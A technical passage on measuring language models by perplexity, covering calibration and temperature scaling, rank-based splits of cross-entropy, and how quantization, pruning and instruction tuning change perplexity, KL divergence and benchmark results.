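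The refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible correction based on the model's predictions alone. It measures how well the model separates likely outcomes from unlikely ones. In the example, the overconfident model's loss of 1.01 bits is the sum of 0.40 bits of calibration error and 0.61 bits of refinement error. The less accurate model has no calibration error and 0.72 bits of refinement error, so the more accurate model has the lower refinement error.

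Berta and colleagues estimate refinement error as the loss after temperature scaling. They trained image classifiers ten times on each of three datasets and compared two ways of choosing which saved version from each run to keep. Choosing by this estimate gave a lower final loss than choosing by the unscaled loss, even though they applied temperature scaling to the chosen version in both cases.

In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) describe why training produces overconfidence. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, it can lower the training loss further by scaling up all its scores. On new examples that it gets wrong, this raises the loss without changing the error rate. In their image experiments, the best temperature rose as training went on, and applying it made the loss and error curves move together again. They also tuned Llama 2 7B on chat transcripts.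 Perplexity was lower after one pass through the data than after two, but correction reversed the order. The correction combined temperature scaling with averaging the parameters of several saved versions, so it is unclear how much of the reversal was due to temperature.

A single temperature works when a model is too confident, or not confident enough, by a similar amount everywhere. Suppose a model is 99% confident but right 85% of the time on half the questions, and 85% confident but right 99% of the time on the other half. Its average loss is 0.63 bits per answer. The best single temperature lowers this only to 0.57, because the two halves need opposite corrections. Correcting each half separately would lower it to 0.35.

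The temperature also has to suit the text being scored. A temperature fitted on 16-digit parity strings would not correct the overconfidence on 128-digit strings. Fitting another on the long strings requires the right answers, and an evaluator who has those can measure accuracy directly. This is less of a problem for ordinary text, because the text contains the right next tokens.

Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so it can't repair the copying error or show whether a speech model puts its remaining probability on similar-sounding rival words. It can also hide overconfidence, which wastes bits when an application uses the probabilities directly, as a file compressor does. For such applications, the loss before recalibration is the right one to compare.

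### Splitting off the rank of the right token

Another way to separate accuracy from confidence is to look only at the order in which a model ranks the tokens. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, group the tokens of a text by $e$, the number of other tokens that the model considered more probable than the right one. Let $p_e$ be the share of tokens in each group and $Q_e$ the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens in it. If $C$ is the sum of all the $Q_e$ and $q_e = Q_e/C$, the cross-entropy splits exactly into three parts:

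$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_e p_e \log_2 p_e}_{\text{error-entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_e p_e \log_2 \frac{p_e}{q_e}}_{\text{self-alignment}} - \underbrace{\log_2 C}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The error-entropy depends only on ranks, so changing the temperature doesn't affect it. The self-alignment term measures how much the model's probabilities differ from how often it ranks the right token first, second and so on. The confidence term is larger when the model gives high probabilities to the right tokens in every group.

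In the two-choice example, $C$ is 1 and the confidence term is zero. The overconfident model's loss splits into 0.61 bits of error-entropy and 0.40 bits of self-alignment, which equal its refinement and calibration error, respectively. With a full vocabulary, the two ways of splitting the loss generally give different numbers.

Yan and colleagues computed the parts for 32 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia, C4 and computer code. They fitted power laws in model size to the loss and to each part. The table gives the share of variance each fit explains across all 32 models.

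| Text | Cross-entropy | Error-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 84% | 86% |
| C4 | 87% | 90% |
| Code | 67% | 72% |

Within single families of models, error-entropy fitted better than cross-entropy in seven of nine comparisons. The margin was usually small, but for GPT-2 on code the fit to error-entropy explained 93% of the variance and the fit to cross-entropy 7%. The other two parts of cross-entropy showed no consistent trend with model size.

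These results show that the rank part follows model size slightly more regularly than the whole loss does. Yan and colleagues argue that it tracks performance better too, but they don't test this by comparing error-entropy with benchmark scores. The mixed fits also combine models with different tokenizers, and the tokenizer affects both ranks and losses.

Error-entropy is also flawed in principle, because it is low whenever the right token's rank is predictable, even if the model ranks that token poorly. A model that always ranked the right token second would have an error-entropy of zero and an accuracy of zero. Trained models don't behave like this, but a small difference in error-entropy doesn't necessarily mean a difference in accuracy. Until someone tests error-entropy against task results, loss after recalibration is the safer choice.

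### Calibration of base models on ordinary text

Base models are usually well calibrated on ordinary text because of how they are trained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simple version of the argument. Training minimises cross-entropy, so if multiplying a group of a model's probabilities by some factor, and rescaling the rest, would lower the cross-entropy, a model flexible enough to make that change should already have made it by the end of training.

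Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far this holds for 45 open base models on web pages from August 2026. For the Pythia and Qwen models, they sorted predictions by the probability of the most probable token and compared that probability with how often the token was right. The average gap was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. They also fitted corrections on half the pages and measured how much these lowered the loss on the other half. Some corrections changed only the temperature, and others adjusted the whole distribution over the vocabulary.

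| Model family | Models | Calibration gap, points | Largest gain from temperature, thousandths of a bit per byte | Largest gain from a flexible correction, thousandths of a bit per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 0.4–1.6 | 0.41 | 3.6 |
| DataDecide | 11 | not reported | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Delphi | 11 | not reported | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.6–1.3 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 | 6 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

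The best correction saved at most about 0.001 bits per token for the Qwen models, less than a twentieth of Gemma 3 27B's narrow lead over Mixtral 8x7B on WikiText-2. The largest savings, about 0.017 bits per token, were for very small models. So on ordinary web pages, this kind of miscalibration could reverse the order of two larger base models only if they differed by no more than a few thousandths of a bit per token.

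The gains are lower limits on the calibration error, since a better correction might save more. The corrections also used only the model's predictions, not the text, so a model that was overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about news could look well calibrated on a mixture of the two.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested base models on four sets of open-ended questions and found that they are also fairly well calibrated on the meaning of their answers. But good calibration on human text does not carry over to long passages that a model writes itself. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with their loss on human text. As the generated text grew longer, its entropy per step rose and its quality fell. The entropy rose at similar rates in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

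Training many times on the same text can also worsen calibration. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained an ordinary next-token model with one billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens, 64 times over. After a while the loss on held-out text rose, even as scores on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving. The surprisal of the right answers went up, but that of the wrong answers went up more, so the model chose correctly more often. The paper suggests that repetition made the model overconfident on some stretches of text. Fitting a temperature at each stage of training would test this. If overconfidence is the cause, the corrected loss should keep falling.

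Training after the base stage often optimises something other than cross-entropy, and then the argument for good calibration no longer applies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but it became much less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers.

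## Compressed and fine-tuned models with similar scores

Developers compress trained models so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, usually 4 to 8 instead of 16, and pruning sets a share of the parameters to zero. To check for damage, developers compare the compressed model's perplexity with the original's, usually on WikiText-2. The difference is often only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Both models use the same tokenizer and can be tested on the same text, so this is one of the fairest comparisons perplexity allows. But a compressed model can match the original's perplexity and still make different predictions.

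### Equal perplexity, different predictions

Suppose the original model gives the right tokens at two positions a probability of 1/2 each, and the compressed model gives them 1/4 and 1. The surprisals change from 1 and 1 bits to 2 and 0 bits, so the total is still 2 bits and the perplexity is the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this cancellation on WikiText-2. The compressed models' log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added, and such noise leaves the average unchanged however large it is.

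The KL divergence from the original model to the compressed one avoids the problem. Let $p_t$ be the original's probabilities for the token at position $t$, $q_t$ the compressed model's, and $T$ the number of positions. Then

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log_2\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The inner sum is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel. If only two tokens were possible at each position in the example, the divergence would be 0.21 bits at the first position. At the second it would be infinite, because the compressed model has ruled out a token to which the original gave a probability of 1/2.

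$D$ compares the compressed model with the original, whereas the reducible loss compares a model with the text. If the test text were sampled from the original model, compression would raise the loss by exactly $D$ on average. Human text is not such a sample, so compression can move some predictions closer to it, and the loss can rise by less than $D$ or even fall. *REAL-Q* (2026), a paper on quantization, points out that this is especially likely for models tuned after pretraining, because the tuning does not aim for the lowest perplexity. The paper therefore uses KL divergence as its main measure of how faithful a compressed model is to the original.

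Very small divergences are easy to miscalculate. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard PyTorch function on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model running in 16-bit precision. For two 8-bit versions that were almost identical to the original, the function understated the average divergence by 19.0% and 4.4%, and it gave impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. Computing the divergence from the model's raw scores, before converting them to probabilities, was much more accurate in a related test.

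### Answers that flip

*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to compare perplexity with what compressed models could still do. The researchers pruned and quantized Vicuna, a family of chat models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. Perplexity hardly changed until they had removed 45 to 60% of the parameters. On factual questions, though, the pruned models stayed within 5% of the original's performance only until about 20 to 25% of the parameters were gone, and then got worse quickly. Even 8-bit quantization lowered performance by roughly 8 to 10%. When the prompt contained a document with the answer, models with half their parameters removed still did well, so pruning seems to damage recall of facts more than reading comprehension.

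*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found a similar decline in truthfulness. When a 13-billion-parameter model was pruned with a method called SparseGPT, the share of its answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 50.1% with 10% of the parameters removed to 37.2% with 50% removed.

Dutta and colleagues then showed that accuracy can miss changes too. They measured flips, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Six ways of quantizing models kept accuracy within 2% of the 16-bit original on seven tests, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one of the six, an 8-bit method, caused almost no flips.

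Accuracy changes little because wrong answers change more often than right ones. A model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance can change them. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right, then at these rates 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 points even though 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

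Flips may not matter if the benchmark closely resembles the intended use. To test a different use, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests. The 16-bit Llama 2 70B chat model scored 7.43 out of 10, and its 4-bit versions scored between 6.80 and 7.02. Some smaller models scored higher after compression, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's grades.

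### Perplexity rise beside task scores

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives perplexity and five benchmark scores for versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made with llama.cpp. The table shows the original and three 3-bit versions, with the rise in loss calculated from the perplexities.

| Version | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Rise, bits per token | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of five |
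|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 7.32 | | 77.6 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| 3-bit, large | 7.81 | 0.09 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| 3-bit, medium | 7.96 | 0.12 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| 3-bit, small | 8.96 | 0.29 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 65.5 |

A rise of 0.09 bits per token went with a loss of 3.6 points on GSM8K and a gain of 1 point on HellaSwag. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the loss is a little over two standard errors even if we treat the two scores as independent. The results probably differ because GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution in many steps, where one wrong step can spoil the rest, while HellaSwag is multiple-choice and only requires the right option to stay ranked first.

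The relation is looser across different models. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) quantized four models to between 8 and 2 bits. The table shows the rise in bits per token on WikiText-2 and the change in points on the ARC science questions, both relative to the 8-bit versions. It doesn't use the unquantized models as the baseline because their perplexities are much lower than the 8-bit ones, probably because the two were scored with different software or settings.

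| Version | Llama 3.2 3B: rise | ARC | Llama 3.1 8B: rise | ARC | Mistral 7B: rise | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 0.001 | −0.7 | 0.005 | +0.4 | 0.004 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit | 0.038 | −0.8 | 0.040 | +0.3 | 0.016 | +0.2 |
| 3-bit | 0.161 | −2.4 | 0.145 | +0.4 | 0.049 | −1.6 |
| 2-bit | 0.728 | −8.6 | 0.629 | −1.4 | 0.267 | −2.8 |

With 3-bit compression, Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose by 0.145 bits per token with no drop in accuracy, while Mistral 7B's loss rose a third as much and its accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Changes of a point or two could be chance. With 2-bit compression, all three models got worse, but the two Llama models had similar rises in loss and their accuracy fell by 1.4 and 8.6 points.

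The damage also depends on the quantization method, not only on the number of bits per parameter. In *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025), GPTQ raised the loss of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on WikiText-2 by 0.12 bits per token at about 4 bits per parameter, 0.47 at 3 and 5.0 at 2. The paper's own method raised it by 0.03, 0.18 and 1.04 at the same sizes. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that KL divergence stayed small at 4 bits for models of every size tested, but that the models' behavior changed substantially at 2 bits.

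### Choosing among versions close to the original

Most people who download a quantized model choose among versions that all work fairly well. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) asked whether perplexity or KL divergence helps people choose among such versions. They collected 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Mistral's Devstral, a coding model, and ran each on benchmarks covering code, mathematics, tool use and general knowledge.

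| Versions compared | Measure | Rank correlation with score, Qwen | Rank correlation with score, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | KL divergence | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| All | Ratio of perplexities | −0.68 | −0.87 |
| Close to the original | KL divergence | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Close to the original | Ratio of perplexities | 0.09 | −0.25 |

Across all versions, perplexity and KL divergence both separated the badly damaged models from the rest, and KL divergence was no better at this. Neither could rank the versions close to the original. Nikolić and colleagues had set the boundary of this group at the point where the correlation disappeared, so they checked the result by selecting versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score. The correlations were still close to zero. This check also has a weakness, because score differences of less than 1% may be mostly noise, which no measure could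 predict.

A change in score is the number of answers a version gains minus the number it loses, divided by the number of questions. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence correlates with the sum of gains and losses, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral in the close group, but is a poor predictor of the difference between them. If 100 of 1,000 answers change, the score falls by 0.4 points when 48 of the changes are improvements and rises by 0.4 when 52 are. They also found that when only one of two versions solved a coding problem, it was the version with the lower divergence on that problem 42 to 49% of the time, which is worse than chance.

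KL divergence therefore has little advantage over perplexity for someone who wants the best score. It is better for measuring how much a model has changed, which matters when a compressed model has to behave like the original, for example in software that developers have already tested with the original. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) likewise recommends divergence as a check on fidelity but not as evidence that answers are correct.

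### From divergence to changed choices

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often compression changes a model's most probable next token. She tested 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, giving each copy the same preceding text as its original. For small disturbances, the share of top tokens that changed was proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling a small disturbance doubles the shift in the gap between the top two tokens but quadruples the divergence. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens.

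The constant in this relation varied about fourfold across models and texts, so a divergence of 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) per token corresponds to a change in between 1.3% and 5.7% of choices. The same average divergence can come from large changes at a few tokens or small changes at many, and many small changes alter more choices. Divergences measured on different texts are therefore not directly comparable.

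Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, avoids most of this. In Felicio's data, the share of changed choices was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The ratio also held for 37 of 38 copies in a later test on three new models, but on computer code it fell below 1 for two of the models.

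### A threshold for quantized models

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) give the best evidence for a usable limit. They quantized four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, giving more bits to the most sensitive layers. They aimed for about 99% overlap between the compressed and original probabilities, meaning a total variation of about 1%. To reach this, the models averaged 5.0 to 6.6 bits per parameter, and each kept at least 99.3% of its original average score on seven benchmark measures. They say that an overlap of 99% generally means a KL divergence well below 0.01 nats per token.

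Above that level, the results depend on the model. Helcig and colleagues also tested two other methods, QTIP and YAQA, which gave these results:

| Method and model | Bits per parameter | KL divergence, bits per token | Overlap | Share of benchmark score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 0.022 | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| QTIP, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.025 | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| QTIP, Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 0.035 | 95.4% | 99.9% |
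| QTIP, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 0.074 | 91.7% | 96.0% |

The 70-billion-parameter model lost almost none of its score at a divergence of 0.035 bits, while the smaller one lost 2% at 0.025. Helcig and colleagues propose measuring one compressed version of a model and assuming that the score falls linearly as divergence grows. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 4-bit result predicts a loss of about 6% for the 3-bit version, but the measured loss was 4%. The researchers recommend the method only for versions close to the original, where it is reasonably accurate.

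As a practical rule, a quantized model can be treated as equivalent to the original on benchmarks if its KL divergence from the original is below about 0.014 bits per token, measured on text like the text it will handle. Helcig and colleagues computed the divergence over only the original's ten most probable tokens, so a full calculation will differ slightly. If the divergence is higher but the loss has risen by less than about 0.1 bits per token, only a test on the intended task can show whether the model's performance has dropped. If the loss has risen by 0.1 or more, the model will probably do worse on multi-step problems, as in Kurt's results. The evidence doesn't support a similar limit for pruning, because Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruned models lost facts while their perplexity barely changed.

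Models with equivalent benchmark scores can still write different answers. If the most probable token changes at a random 1% of positions, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of staying exactly the same. A compressed model may also write more tokens, which takes extra compute that its score doesn't show. On GSM8K, an ordinary 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B wrote 2.9% more reasoning tokens than the original, while the version with 5.7 bits per parameter wrote no more.

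### Why instruction tuning raises perplexity

Instruction tuning trains a base model further on requests paired with good answers, and developers often follow it with reinforcement learning from human ratings. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text. The tuned models had higher perplexity on web pages, scientific papers and news, and even on conversations with chat assistants.

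Web pages often continue in ways that a helpful assistant would avoid. After "What is the capital of France?", a page of quiz questions may continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", while a tuned model assigns more probability to an answer. Tuning raises the probability of the answer by lowering that of other continuations, so the loss on the quiz page rises. When Li and colleagues had the models continue their own text, the most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9 in the tuned models, compared with well below 0.7 in the base models. The tuned models' answers were also repetitive. Of 100 answers to the same prompt, about 60 contained the same ten-token phrase.

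Li and colleagues suggest that this predictability helps a model write long, coherent answers, because it can rely on what it will write later. They also trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the tuned ones still predicted it worse. So a little more training would not undo the loss of predictive ability, although the experiment doesn't show that every way of tuning must cause it.

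Published perplexities show roughly how large the effect is. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* reports 11.01 on WikiText-2 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and Rababah and colleagues report 8.16 for the unquantized base model, a difference of 0.43 bits per token. On C4 the figures are 13.49 and 11.47, a difference of 0.23 bits. The settings may not match, which makes even the direction of the effect uncertain for Llama 3.1 8B. Kurt reports 7.32 for the tuned model, which is worse than Rababah and colleagues' 6.45 for the unquantized base model but better than their 8.12 for the 8-bit version.

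A difference of 0.43 bits would usually separate models of very different sizes. In Taylor and McCoy's table, the 3-billion-parameter and 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models differed by only 0.34 bits. Yet tuning usually makes models better at answering questions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistics, found that tuned models did at least as well overall as their base models in every family it compared, though a few did worse on particular tasks. Ranking base and tuned models together by perplexity would therefore often put the more useful model lower. Perplexity is still useful for comparing base models with each other, or a tuned model with its own quantized versions, as long as a small fall in perplexity isn't counted as an improvement.

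### Equal pretraining loss, different results after tuning

Developers also use loss to choose which base model to tune, assuming that the better predictor will become the better assistant. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found three kinds of exception. Models kept improving on later tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Models trained in the ordinary way also did better than models trained to the same loss with an adversarial method. The paper's explanation is that many parameter settings give the same loss, and ordinary training tends to end at settings that adapt well to new tasks.

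The effect was strongest when the loss was close to its lowest possible value, where it is no longer a useful way to distinguish good models from better ones. Similarly, Henighan and colleagues found that image classification kept improving while the image loss was almost flat. The effect does not necessarily contradict the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, because a model trained on ordinary web text may still be well above the lowest possible loss.

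In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. One was pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They argue that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to any change, so tuning does more harm to what the model has already learned.

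Later work suggests that the amount of text is not the only cause. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) ties the problem to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate toward the end of pretraining, and a study it cites reports that leaving it high improves later tuning. The weight-decay experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since models with similar pretraining loss differed in accuracy after further training. Developers may therefore be able to avoid overtraining by changing the training settings instead of stopping early.

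If long pretraining makes parameters more sensitive to any change, it should also make a model easier to damage by quantization, which changes every parameter slightly. One could test this by quantizing both versions of OLMo-1B in the same way and measuring each one's KL divergence from its unquantized original.
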